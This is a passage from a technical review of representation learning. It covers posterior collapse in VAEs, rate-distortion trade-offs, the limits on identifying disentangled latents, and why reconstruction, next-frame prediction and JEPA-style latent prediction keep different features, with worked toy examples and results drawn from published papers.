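| A network sets the noise variance separately for each output | A score that can grow without limit, mostly bad reconstructions | Use one shared variance |
| The decoder models the data without the latent | Good score, poor reconstructions | Weaken the decoder or set a target rate |
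| Bad local optimum | Poor score, poor reconstructions | Change the architecture or the training |

### What the remedies give up

A weaker decoder is a different likelihood, so the Bayesian interpretation still holds, but the model captures fine detail less well. Alemi and colleagues found that simple decoders did systematically worse than autoregressive ones at the lowest rates, but that the two performed similarly on MNIST at rates above about 22 nats.

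Reweighting the rate is easier to implement, but it can't single out an intermediate point on a line of tied models. On the line D + R = H, the loss D + βR equals H + (β − 1)R. For the eight coin flips, β = 0.9 gives 8 − 0.1R, which is lowest when the latent copies everything, and β = 1.1 gives 8 + 0.1R, which is lowest when it stores nothing. No β singles out the model that stores three flips. Real model families are limited enough that changing β can select intermediate rates, as in the MNIST table.

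With a Gaussian decoder, reweighting has a Bayesian interpretation. Lucas and colleagues point out that multiplying the KL term by β gives the same updates, up to the learning rate, as multiplying the noise variance by β. Reweighting therefore amounts to choosing a different noise level, for which the modeller can still report a valid ELBO. This interpretation may not hold for other decoders, and Wang and colleagues note that the optimum of a reweighted objective no longer approximates the maximum-likelihood estimate. Annealing, another common method, raises β from 0 to 1 during training, but Lucas and colleagues found that the latent variables typically collapsed again once ordinary training resumed.

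A target rate can select any point on the line. This doesn't lower the evidence when the models are truly tied, as the toy problem showed, but it can force a lower ELBO when the model family is limited. The data also don't determine what the target rate should be. Alemi and colleagues knew the right rate in the toy problem because they had generated the data.

Newer remedies change the training in other ways. In *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, Song, Kim and Lee (2025) add a loss for reconstructing the latent, designed to avoid the architectural constraints of methods that guarantee identifiable latents. Demisse's method gives the decoder a less noisy latent than the one the KL term penalises. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, no dimension collapsed under this method, and it scored 3.494 bits per dimension against 3.518 for the standard VAE (lower is better).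 However, an ELBO needs the same distribution in both terms, so the new method's score may not be a valid bound on the evidence, and the similar scores are weak evidence that the two models fit equally well. This doesn't weaken the finding that the standard VAE collapsed.

### The right rate with the wrong contents

Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018) argue in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* that even a latent with exactly the desired rate may hold the wrong information, or hold the right information in a form that the next program can't use. They propose usefulness as a third dimension alongside rate and distortion.

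In the coin-flip example, there are 56 ways to store three of the eight flips, all with rate 3 and distortion 5. If the task depends on the first flip, 35 of them are useless for it because they leave that flip out. The way a latent encodes information also matters. Suppose a latent stores the first flip and whether the first two flips agree. These two numbers determine the second flip, but a linear probe can't compute it from them.

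Tschannen and colleagues imagine two image models. One stores where objects are and leaves their appearance to the decoder, while the other makes blurrier reconstructions but stores which objects are present. The second can be better for classification even with a lower rate and higher distortion, but the first is better for finding objects. They conclude that nobody can guarantee a representation will be useful without knowing the task in advance. If the task is to predict a known label y, the modeller can measure distortion on y instead of on the image x, and the trade-off between rate and distortion then reflects usefulness.

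### Many latents for the same data

Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if it captures each true cause of the data in its own latent dimension. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the data alone can't ensure that a model learns one, even if the model fits the data perfectly.

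Suppose a car's position z₁ and the brightness of the scene z₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables. Define two new latents, u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are also independent standard Gaussians because the transformation is orthogonal. A decoder that inverts the transformation before drawing the scene gives exactly the same p(x), yet each new latent mixes position with brightness. Locatello and colleagues show that for any prior with two or more independent dimensions there are infinitely many such remappings, including nonlinear ones. More data can't distinguish the resulting models, because they all give the same distribution over observations.

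They also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven data sets. Random seeds and settings such as regularisation strength mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. The theorem covers arbitrary data, though, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that structure in real data may lead some models to the right solution in practice.

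Independent sources can be recovered when they are not Gaussian and the decoder is linear. Recovering them with a nonlinear decoder requires further assumptions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) assumes that the sources depend on another observed variable and are independent once that variable is known.

Time can play a similar role. Suppose the car's position has a correlation of 0.95 from one frame to the next, brightness has a correlation of 0.2, and the two change independently. The rotation is undetectable in shuffled frames. In video, the covariance between u₁ in one frame and u₂ in the next is (0.95 − 0.2)/2 = 0.375, so a model whose latents evolve independently can't use the rotated version. If the correlations were equal, the covariance would be zero and the ambiguity would return. Paired views also help, because a difference in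 brightness alone changes only one true latent but changes both rotated latents. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proposes another principle for identifying disentangled latents. A later section covers what predictive models can identify.

How much this matters depends on how the latents are used. Forecasts that use the whole posterior are unaffected, because an invertible remapping loses no information. A linear probe can undo a rotation but not an arbitrary nonlinear mixture. Adjusting the car's position by changing a single number requires the true latents, or something close to them.

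### The Bayesian reply

A defender of generative models can answer that these faults lie in the model class and in approximate inference, not in Bayesian reasoning. A collapsed model breaks the condition the sufficiency proof depends on, so its useless latent doesn't contradict the proof. The defender can also describe the remedies as modelling choices, such as learning the noise variance, weakening the decoder, choosing a likelihood that differs for every z, or adding a transition distribution.

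Approximate inference is a weak explanation for these problems. In Wang and colleagues' cluster example, the posterior collapses even with exact inference, and Locatello and colleagues' theorem concerns p(x) itself, which does not depend on the inference method. Approximation can even help identify the latents. In the linear model, rotating the latents leaves the exact evidence unchanged, but Lucas and colleagues proved that an encoder restricted to independent dimensions picks out the individual principal components (the directions in which the data vary most), provided their variances differ.

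In the coin-flip example, the empty model and the copying model both give the correct distribution over the data, so the evidence can't distinguish them. Testing whether a different prior would raise the evidence doesn't distinguish them either. The test in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds on Negative Log Likelihood* (Lastras-Montaño, 2019) averages p(x | z) / p(x) over the training examples. If this average is at most 1 for every z, no other prior gives higher evidence with the same likelihood. A fully collapsed model passes because p(x | z) = p(x), which makes the average exactly 1 for every z.

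A Bayesian model can therefore include an assumption that makes its latent variables useful, but maximising the evidence doesn't reliably produce such an assumption. It has to come from knowledge of the task or of how the data arose.

### Checks to run after fitting

Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting rate and distortion separately, and doing this on held-out data is the check that takes the least computation. A rate near zero means the latent holds almost no information about the input. A high rate doesn't prove that the latent is informative, because the rate also includes any mismatch between the prior and the latents' overall distribution. For example, with a standard normal prior, an encoder that returned a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 for every input would have a rate of 0.5 nats per dimension, even though its latent would hold no information about the input.

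The next check is the KL divergence of each dimension. For a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and variance σ² and a standard Gaussian prior, it is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1) nats. Lucas and colleagues count a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence is below a small threshold, such as 0.01 nats, for at least 99% of inputs. Trying several thresholds is worthwhile, as is measuring how much the posterior mean varies across inputs, which exposes the constant encoder above. Demisse counts a dimension as active if the variance of its mean exceeds 0.01. Some collapsed dimensions are harmless, so the count matters less than whether the remaining dimensions hold what the user needs.

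Drawing several reconstructions from the same latent helps to show what information the latent holds. Features that stay the same across them, such as the identity of a digit, probably come from the latent, and features that vary come from the decoder. This check matters most with autoregressive decoders, which may produce a convincing image without using the latent.

The last step is to fit probes for the quantities the task needs and for the known distractors, using a small labelled set and several training seeds. If a linear probe fails and a small nonlinear one succeeds, the information is present but not linearly decodable. If both fail, it is probably missing. The probes should use the same version of the latent as the final system, whether sample or mean, because Locatello and colleagues found that the dimensions of the encoder's samples could be nearly uncorrelated while those of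 its means were correlated. If the rate is healthy and the probes can recover distractors such as the leaves but not task quantities such as the cars, the next things to check are the size of the latent and the noise model.

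## Finding out why reconstruction keeps the wrong features

When a latent holds the leaves but not the cars, replacing the decoder with latent prediction may be the wrong fix. The cause could be a small latent, a poor noise model, or leaves that are easier to forecast than the cars. In the last case, latent prediction would keep the leaves too. An example with two numbers per frame and a single latent separates these causes, and a reader can work out every loss in it by hand.

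### Two channels and one latent

The first number, s, is the signal. It behaves like the car's sideways distance in the Kalman filter example, with coefficient 0.95, fresh noise of variance 0.0975 and an overall variance of 1. The second number, n, is the distractor. It is white noise, meaning that each value is independent of all the others, and its variance is 9. The two channels don't affect each other. The latent is one number, so it can hold s or n but not both. (It could also hold a mixture, but the two pure cases are enough to show how the objectives differ.)

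A linear autoencoder that stores n reconstructs n perfectly and outputs the mean of s, so its squared error is 1. One that stores s has an error of 9, so training selects n. In general, a linear autoencoder with k latents, trained on squared error, keeps the k leading principal components. This rule takes no account of time or of what the features are for, and its result depends on the units. Recording n in units ten times as large would cut its variance to 0.09, and the autoencoder would then keep s, although the scene would be the same.

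*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) is the best-known evidence that this matters for photographs. A classifier trained on TinyImagenet, a set of small labelled photographs, reached 45% accuracy when the images kept only the leading components, which held 90% of the pixel variance. It reached 55% when they kept only the trailing components, which held 20%. Autoencoders also learned the leading components first and the more useful ones last. Two autoencoders with the same reconstruction error could give classification accuracies as different as 50% and almost 90% on a ten-class task.

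The case against reconstruction still had exceptions. Balestriero and LeCun found that in images without backgrounds, reconstruction and classification needed largely the same components. They also proved that training a network to restore hidden patches of an image can help, while training it to remove added Gaussian noise doesn't.

### Predicting the next frame

A model trained to predict the next frame in pixels keeps s instead of n. White noise is unpredictable, so n contributes an error of 9 whatever the latent stores. Storing s adds an error of 0.0975, for a total of 9.0975, while storing n adds 1, for a total of 10. This model also decodes every pixel, so the decoder did not cause the autoencoder's failure in this example.

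*Dimensionality reduction to maximize prediction generalization capability* (2020) turns this into a method called PredPCA. PredPCA computes the best forecast of the next input from recent inputs, then runs principal components analysis on the forecast instead of the input. Here the forecast of n is always zero, so the only component left is s. The paper shows mathematically and in simulations that PredPCA filters out unpredictable observation noise, unlike ordinary principal components analysis.

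Latent prediction needs a rule against collapse, so let the latent have variance 1. A latent that stores s then has a prediction error of 0.0975, and one that stores a rescaled n has an error of 1. Latent prediction also keeps s. (In larger problems the kept features must also be able to predict one another, a condition that the next section takes up.)

### The same choice by likelihood

A Bayesian modeller would compare the latents by the evidence each gives the data. The model used here is a state-space model with one latent that follows a transition rule. A decoder multiplies the latent by one weight per channel, and Gaussian noise accounts for the rest. Roweis and Ghahramani, in *A Unifying Review of Linear Gaussian Models*, showed that principal components analysis, factor analysis and the Kalman filter are all variations on one generative model of this sort. The three versions below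 differ only in their noise assumptions.

The score is the average negative log-likelihood per time step, in nats, and lower is better. A Gaussian channel whose forecast has the correct mean and variance v contributes ½ ln(2πe·v). Treating s as noise of variance 1 gives 1.42 nats, and treating n as noise of variance 9 gives 2.52. Forecasting s from its own past gives 0.25, because the remaining variance is 0.0975.

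| Noise model | Latent stores n | Latent stores s |
|---|---|---|
| Variance fixed at 1 in both channels | 3.94 | at least 6.39 |
| One learned variance, shared by both channels | 3.94 | at least 4.35 |
| A learned variance for each channel | 3.94 | 2.77 |

In the top row, a latent that stores s leaves n to a noise model that assumes a variance of 1, but n's real variance is 9. This adds 5.42 nats to the loss. The predicted distribution of s can't be narrower than the assumed noise, so s adds at least 0.97 nats more. Ordinary squared error also assumes that every channel is equally noisy, which is why it also selects n.

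Learning a shared variance doesn't solve the problem. If the latent stores s, the best shared value is about 4.55, which is too small for n and much too large for s. If the latent stores n, the noise only has to account for s, and a shared variance of 1 fits s exactly. *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2020) gives the general formula for the version without time. The model keeps the leading components, and the learned variance equals the average variance of the components it drops.

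With a separate variance for each channel, the noise model can give n its full variance of 9 and s almost none. The latent can then encode s, and doing so scores 1.164 nats per step better than encoding n.

That margin is the *predictive information* of s, the mutual information between its past and its future. For a channel of this kind with coefficient a, it is −½ ln(1 − a²), which is 1.164 for a = 0.95. The margin takes this value because a channel left to the noise model adds its full entropy to the expected negative log-likelihood, while a channel that the latent follows adds only the entropy that remains once its past is known. White noise has no predictive information at any variance, so storing n gains nothing. Once the noise model is flexible enough, the likelihood ranks channels by how well their past predicts their future, regardless of their variance.

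*Unsupervised Discovery of Temporal Structure in Noisy Data with Dynamical Components Analysis* (2019) maximises predictive information directly, without fitting a generative model. In one test, the researchers embedded the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system with three variables, in 30 dimensions and added white noise that was stronger in some directions than others. When the noise had more variance than the system, principal components analysis mostly extracted noise, while dynamical components analysis still recovered the dynamics.

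The transition distribution matters as much as the noise model. Shuffling the frames leaves s with no usable past. A model with a separate noise variance for each channel then scores 3.94 whichever channel it stores, and the same with an empty latent, because the noise model can describe two independent channels by itself. For models of single frames, *HePPCAT* (2021) states that maximum likelihood recovers the leading principal components when all channels share one noise variance, but generally doesn't when each has its own. Giving each channel its own variance therefore removes the pull towards large distractors, but storing s improves the score only when the model can use the past of s to predict it.

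### When the distractor lasts

The motion of swaying leaves is correlated over time, unlike white noise, and clouds and shadows drift for minutes. The table shows which channel each objective keeps as n becomes more persistent, with the variance of n held at 9. In each bracket, the first number is the loss for the channel the objective keeps, and the second is the loss for the other channel.

| Objective | n is white noise | n has coefficient 0.9 | n has coefficient 0.99 |
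|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the current frame | n (1 against 9) | n (1 against 9) | n (1 against 9) |
| Predict the next frame in pixels | s (9.10 against 10) | n (2.71 against 9.10) | n (1.18 against 9.10) |
| Predict the next latent, variance 1 | s (0.0975 against 1) | s (0.0975 against 0.19) | n (0.0199 against 0.0975) |
| Likelihood with a variance for each channel | s (2.77 against 3.94) | s (2.77 against 3.11) | n (1.98 against 2.77) |

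Pixel prediction switches to n once the coefficient of n reaches only about 0.32, because even a poor forecast of a large channel removes a lot of squared error. PredPCA has the same threshold here. *Dimensionality reduction to maximize prediction generalization capability* suggests that the method tolerates noise with some persistence, provided the noise fades faster than the signal. In this example, the noise must also be small.

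Latent prediction and the likelihood with separate variances switch from keeping s to keeping n only when n becomes more persistent than s, at a coefficient of 0.95. The switch is correct by both objectives' criteria, since n is then easier to forecast, but neither objective contains any information about which channel the user cares about. At a coefficient of 0.99, replacing a well-specified generative model with latent prediction would not change which channel is kept.

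### Why images make the noise model hard

Separate variances solved the two-channel problem because n had a channel to itself. In a photograph, a distractor spreads over many pixels. Suppose the camera records two pixels, (s + n)/√2 and (s − n)/√2. If the latent stores s, the error is n/√2 in one pixel and −n/√2 in the other, so when one is too bright, the other is too dark by the same amount. A model with a variance for each pixel treats these errors as independent. The two pixels have identical statistics, so it is natural to give them equal variances, which makes this the earlier shared-variance model rotated by 45 degrees. Storing n again gets the lower score, 3.94 against at least 4.35 for storing s. A noise model that includes the covariance between the pixels brings the score for s back to 2.77.

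Two pixels have only one covariance between them, but a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values and about 19 billion distinct variances and covariances. *Structured Uncertainty in the Observation Space of Variational Autoencoders* (2022) calls a full covariance matrix infeasible for all but very small images. It uses a compressed form whose size grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and fixes part of that covariance to a small constant because the variance otherwise exploded and made training unstable.

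Real VAEs do leave errors with this kind of structure. In *Training VAEs Under Structured Residuals* (2018), a VAE with independent pixel noise, trained on colour images, left residuals that were highly structured and strongly correlated across the red, green and blue channels. The paper's remedy lets each pixel depend directly on a limited set of other pixels. The earlier method it builds on worked only for small greyscale images.

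*Structured Uncertainty Prediction Networks* (2018) points out that in most image models the noise term mainly accounts for the model's own errors, not randomness in the input. The paper trains a network to predict the covariance of these errors while keeping the generative model fixed. This can make samples look more realistic, but it can't change which features the latent holds, because the encoder has already been trained.

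A very flexible noise model brings back a problem from the previous section. If it can describe everything in a single frame, including the cars, a model of single frames need not use its latent. The designer needs a noise model flexible enough to describe the leaves but not the cars, which requires knowing something about both.

### A testbed with a known answer

The two-channel example is small enough to solve on paper. Two research groups trained networks on a larger system of the same type. In the version that Potapov and colleagues call the TV-series testbed, four hidden signal variables rotate slowly and shrink a little at each step while random noise keeps them moving. Four distractor variables evolve separately, each keeping 0.9 of its previous value and adding fresh noise. The model sees 20 numbers per step:

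xₜ = C sₜ + D(σ dₜ) + eₜ

Here s is the signal, d the distractor and e a little sensor noise. The matrices C and D spread the signal and distractor over the 20 observed channels, and σ sets the distractor's strength. Each model compresses x to four latents. The score is the R² of a linear probe, the share of the true signal's variance that the probe explains on new data.

*VJEPA* (2026), which introduced a probabilistic version of JEPA, used a nearly identical system. It set the latent size equal to the number of signal variables to force a choice between signal and distractor. The table gives R² for the signal on test data.

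| Distractor scale σ | VAE | Next-frame pixel predictor | JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.93 |

The pixel predictor does only slightly better than the VAE because the distractor here is large and fairly persistent, as the middle column of the earlier table suggests. The reconstruction models were ahead when the distractor was weak. The JEPA results come from a single random seed, and in other runs the JEPA sometimes collapsed to an R² below 0.5 at intermediate noise levels. The probabilistic versions were more stable.

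In Potapov and colleagues' first comparison, the VAE's score fell to about zero as σ rose, while JEPA's stayed high. They found this suspiciously extreme and looked for the reason. The comparison was unequal because the JEPA trained on pairs of consecutive frames and the VAE didn't. They gave the VAE the same predictor and an extra loss for decoding the predicted next frame. Its score no longer fell to zero, but it typically stayed between 10% and 20%.

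They then tried to follow the generative model more closely, with a reconstruction loss on the next frame and a prediction loss on the latents. The encoder learned to lower the prediction loss by shrinking the latents. If it halves every latent and the decoder doubles its weights, the reconstruction doesn't change, but the squared prediction error falls to a quarter. Penalising small latents made the reconstruction worse, which they took as a hint that reconstruction and prediction conflict. But this problem is specific to that loss. The transition term in a full ELBO compares two probability distributions, and its value doesn't change if both shrink together.

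The next baseline was an untrained encoder. Random projections of the 20 channels to four latents beat both VAEs, so training had made the representation worse than chance by consistently selecting the wrong features. The two-channel example shows how this can happen. A randomly chosen direction mixes s and n and explains, on average, a quarter of the variance of s, while the trained autoencoder stores only n and explains none of it.

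They also removed reconstruction altogether. They froze a random encoder while training the predictor, then froze the predictor while training the encoder. This simple procedure usually scored a little worse than JEPA and sometimes better, though results varied a lot between runs.

Principal components analysis explained the pattern. The first four components scored about the same as the VAE and failed as the noise grew. Components five to eight held the signal and outperformed JEPA at high noise. As the distractor grew, the signal moved into lower-ranked components, and a model limited to four latents discarded it. Eight latents would have kept it, although PCA does not identify which components are signal and which are distractor.

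Potapov and colleagues used predictability for labels. Their *gated predictive autoencoder* has more latents than the signal needs and reconstructs the input from all of them. A trainable gate selects four latents and passes them to a predictor, and the loss is the sum of the reconstruction and prediction errors. They fixed the length of each latent's encoder weights at 1 to block the shrinking shortcut. On this testbed, the gated model was stable across noise levels and outperformed the other autoencoders and JEPA.

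The method has several limits, some of which the paper states. The gate selects exactly four latents because the researchers knew there were four signal variables. It has trouble when σ is zero, because a distractor that is always zero is perfectly predictable, and adding another loss term only partly fixed this. A related weakness is that fixing the weight length does not fix the size of each latent. Because the gate compares absolute errors, it would select a white-noise channel with variance 0.01, whose prediction error is 0.01, over s, whose error is 0.0975. The whole system is linear, and the paper leaves nonlinear and high-dimensional data as an open question.

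Their working definition of signal as whatever the dynamics make predictable also needs care, because the distractor in this testbed is predictable too, at 0.9 per step. The gate selects the signal because it is more predictable than the distractor. The same gate might select a slower distractor, depending on its size.

The experiment weakens the claim that reconstruction itself was at fault, because the autoencoder and the gated model both reconstruct all 20 channels. The gated model also has enough capacity to represent the distractor and a rule for setting it aside. To do as well with only four latents, a generative model would need a noise model that describes the distractor's correlation across all 20 channels and its persistence over time. The squared error in the VAE describes neither the correlation nor the persistence.

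### When each family needs less help

Unlike videos, photographs have no next frame to predict, so researchers make a second view by distorting the first, for example by cropping it or adding noise. Van Assel and colleagues worked out exactly what linear models learn in this setting. Reconstruction methods restore the original from a distorted copy. Joint-embedding methods, which include JEPA, give two distorted copies similar latents while keeping the latent dimensions uncorrelated and at a fixed scale.

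When the signal, the irrelevant features and the distortions line up along the same directions and data are plentiful, the solutions come down to a score for each direction. Let v be the variance of the data in a direction and a the variance that the distortions add there. Each method keeps the directions with the highest scores:

- Reconstruction: v / √(v + a)
- Joint embedding: v / (v + a)

The joint-embedding score is the correlation between the two distorted views. It lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the size of the distortion relative to the data, much as latent prediction in the two-channel example depended only on how well s predicts itself. The reconstruction score keeps growing with v, so reconstruction always keeps a large enough distractor unless the distortion is enormous.

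Suppose the signal has variance 1 and the distortions add 0.5 to it, while the distractor has variance 9 and the distortions add 0.1. Both methods keep the distractor. To make them drop it, the designer has to add more distortion along the distractor, such as extra leaf movement. Joint embedding needs an added variance of about 4.4, and reconstruction needs about 112. If the distractor's variance is 0.5 instead of 9, reconstruction keeps the signal with no extra distortion. Joint embedding still keeps the distractor, because the distortions disturb it proportionally less than they disturb the signal, and needs an added variance of about 0.15 to drop it.

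Van Assel and colleagues call this requirement *alignment* between the distortions and the irrelevant features, and they derive a threshold that determines which method needs less of it. With a single signal direction, reconstruction needs less alignment when the irrelevant features have lower variance than the signal, and joint embedding needs less when they have higher variance. More unlabelled data doesn't remove the requirement for either method. In supervised learning, by contrast, a linear model with enough labelled examples learns to ignore the irrelevant features whatever the distortions.

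They tested the idea on deep networks by training on photographs corrupted in advance, so each image had the same corruption every time the network saw it. The masked autoencoder (MAE) reconstructs hidden patches of an image. DINO and BYOL are joint-embedding methods that match a network's output to that of a slowly updated copy of itself. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, at the mildest and most severe levels of each corruption.

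| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 | 25.1% |
| DINO | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 | 10.5% |
| BYOL | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 12.4% |

MAE lost more than twice as much as DINO, which used the same network architecture. BYOL used a different one, so its figures are harder to compare. Each method also used its own standard distortions, which matter a great deal according to the theory, so some of the gap may come from the distortions instead of the reconstruction loss.

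Another set of experiments varied the distortions directly, on small photographs from CIFAR-10. With heavy fog in the images, adding a little artificial fog to the training distortions raised the accuracy of SimCLR, another joint-embedding method, from 49.0% to 67.1%. Under the heaviest fog, VICReg rose from 43.5% to 70.9%. The extra distortion improved SimCLR in 67.5% of 80 combinations of corruption type and strength, but for two corruption types, spatter and changes in brightness, SimCLR did best without it. Strong spatter covers the object as well as the background, so it falls outside the theory, which assumes that signal and noise lie in separate directions.

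### Telling the causes apart

A quick test for a model that stores leaves instead of cars is to double the size of the latent and refit the probes. If a probe can now detect the cars, the old latent was too small, and the designer can keep reconstruction and select the useful latents afterwards, by predictability or with a few labels. Running principal components analysis on a sample of the data and probing successive blocks of components is even quicker, but it only detects signals that are linear in the pixels.

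If the larger latent doesn't help, the next thing to check is the residual, the difference between the frame and its reconstruction. If leaves appear in it as patches or outlines, the errors are correlated between pixels, but the independent-noise assumption penalizes each pixel's error separately. A noise model with some covariance between pixels might fix this at a small scale. For large images, latent prediction avoids the need to specify such a model.

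Before switching to prediction, it is worth measuring, on a short stretch of labelled video, how well the next value of the cars and of the leaves can be predicted from their own current values. If the leaves are more predictable, a small latent trained by prediction is also likely to keep them. More video of the same kind won't change that ranking. The designer has to add something that distinguishes the cars, such as the driver's actions, a few labels, or training distortions that move the leaves but not the cars.

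## Predicting in latent space and which features survive

A decoder trains the latent to retain information about the pixels. Without one, the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, so training can lower the loss by making the target easier to predict instead of improving the predictor. Several methods now prevent the extreme case, collapse, fairly well. It is harder to prevent a milder failure in which the latent is full of information that is easy to predict but useless for the task.

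### One training step

A JEPA for video trains on pairs of neighbouring observations. The *context encoder* f turns the current observation, which may be one frame or several, into a latent zₜ. The *target encoder*, either f itself or a slowly updated copy of it, turns the next observation into zₜ₊₁. The predictor h receives zₜ, often with the agent's action aₜ, and outputs a guess at zₜ₊₁. The loss is

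‖h(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² + λR

where R is a penalty on collapsed latents and λ is its weight. Each training step computes this loss for a batch of pairs and adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

*Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) describes how LeWorldModel, a JEPA, plans. The planner encodes an image of the goal, runs the predictor forward for many candidate action sequences, and prefers those whose final latent is closest to the goal's latent. Anything the latent leaves out has no effect on that distance.

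Without R, a constant encoder gets a loss of zero, and ordinary training can drift towards such an encoder from a good starting point. In the earlier car examples, the sideways distance has variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.95 from one step to the next. Suppose the encoder multiplies this distance by a trainable weight w, and the predictor multiplies the result by c. The best c is 0.95, which leaves a loss of 0.0975w². Gradient descent can always lower this loss by shrinking w.

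In real networks, the collapse is often partial. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained a model on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block, using only the prediction loss. A linear probe recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.29, compared with 0.95 when the training also used SIGReg.

### Methods that prevent collapse

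In the example, w appears in both the prediction and the target. When c has its best value, a tiny change to the w in the prediction leaves the loss unchanged, so the pull towards zero comes entirely from the w in the target. A *stop-gradient* removes that pull by treating the target as a fixed number during the update. Many JEPAs also compute the target with a copy of the encoder whose weights move a small fraction of the way towards the current encoder's weights after each step. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) describes the result as a moving target that the predictor has to keep chasing, and notes that I-JEPA, for images, and V-JEPA, for video, both use such a copy.

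The argument assumes that the predictor stays close to its best value, and an encoder with w = 0 still gets a perfect score. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several JEPAs that work at different timescales. Without SIGReg, its latents collapsed on DROID, a large collection of robot-arm videos, varying along only 1 to 14 effective directions out of 384, with or without a stop-gradient on the target.

Another approach, used by VICReg, is to penalise collapsed latents directly with two terms. The variance term adds a penalty of max(0, γ − s) for each latent dimension, where s is that dimension's standard deviation across the batch and γ is a chosen minimum. With γ = 1, a constant encoder receives a penalty of about 1 in every dimension. The covariance term penalises dimensions that vary together. Without it, the encoder could satisfy the variance term by copying a single varying number into every dimension.

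SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, constrains the shape of the distribution as well as its spread. *H-JEPA* gives the steps:

1. Take a batch of n latents and draw many random directions in the latent space.
2. Project every latent onto each direction, which gives n ordinary numbers per direction.
3. For each direction, measure how far those numbers are from a standard Gaussian sample.
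4. Average the result over the directions.

Step 3 uses the *characteristic function*, which for data symmetric about zero is the average of cos(tu) over the projected numbers u, at several values of t. A standard Gaussian gives e^(−t²/2), or about 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 2. If every latent is zero, the average is 1 at every t, so the mismatch is large. A dimension that takes only the values +1 and −1, equally often, has variance 1 and so satisfies VICReg's variance term, but SIGReg penalises it because its average at t = 2 is −0.42 instead of 0.14. The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies using projections, because it implies that a distribution is an isotropic Gaussian if every one-dimensional projection of it is a standard Gaussian.

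With SIGReg, every DROID model in the *H-JEPA* comparison kept a high effective rank, meaning its latents were spread out. But the models trained with only latent prediction and SIGReg still planned little better than a robot that doesn't move, because their latents encoded the wrong features for planning.

### Slow features and fixed backgrounds

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal, Jyothir S V and colleagues, 2022) gave the earliest clear demonstration of this problem. They made short videos of a single dot moving around a square, with noise or small photographs in the background, and gave the model the dot's displacement at each step as the action. When the background changed at every frame, JEPAs trained with VICReg or SimCLR located the dot about as well as a model trained by reconstruction, or better. When each video kept one background throughout,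 the JEPAs could not locate the dot. The reconstruction model still could, except when the background was much brighter than the dot.

Sobal and colleagues showed why the loss permits this. The encoder can copy the background noise into the latent and ignore everything else. The latent then stays constant during each video, so a predictor that returns its input makes no error. Backgrounds differ between videos, so the latents vary across the batch and satisfy the variance term, and because the noise values are independent, they also satisfy the covariance term. The total loss is zero even though the latent contains no information about the dot.

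A follow-up test used three dots. The agent controlled one, another moved at random, and the third stayed still during each video. The table gives the error in each dot's position, where the square has sides of length 1 and lower is better. The probes read latents that the predictor had rolled forward from the first frame, so no model could locate the random dot well, and even a fully supervised one had an error of 0.180 on it.

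| Training method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Predicting the action from two latents | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The latent had 512 dimensions, and three dots have only six coordinates between them, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the result. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in a simple version of Pong, where the game's state has six dimensions and the latent had 192. They trained each model from scratch and then fitted flexible nonlinear probes to test whether the information was present at all. An error of 1 means the probe did no better than guessing the average.

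| Training method | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained random network | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| Latent prediction with SIGReg, default weight | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| Latent prediction with SIGReg, tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Latent prediction with action prediction | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

With the default weight, the model stored the slowly changing score almost perfectly but lost the information about the ball, much of which an untrained network retained. Tuning fixed most of this in Pong but helped much less in two more complicated games. In one of those, where a dinosaur jumps over cactuses, the probe error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training and then climbed back to 1. This failure was not visible in the training loss.

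*H-JEPA* generalises the copying argument to any penalty that depends only on the distribution of single latents, including VICReg, SIGReg and whitening. If backgrounds vary continuously from video to video, some encoder can map them to exactly the distribution that minimises the penalty, and a predictor that copies its input then minimises the whole loss. If every video has the same background, the construction fails because the background has no variation to map to that distribution. Consistent with this, *H-JEPA* reports that SIGReg alone worked on simulated tasks with a fixed camera, while DROID, whose scenes change with every recording, needed another term.

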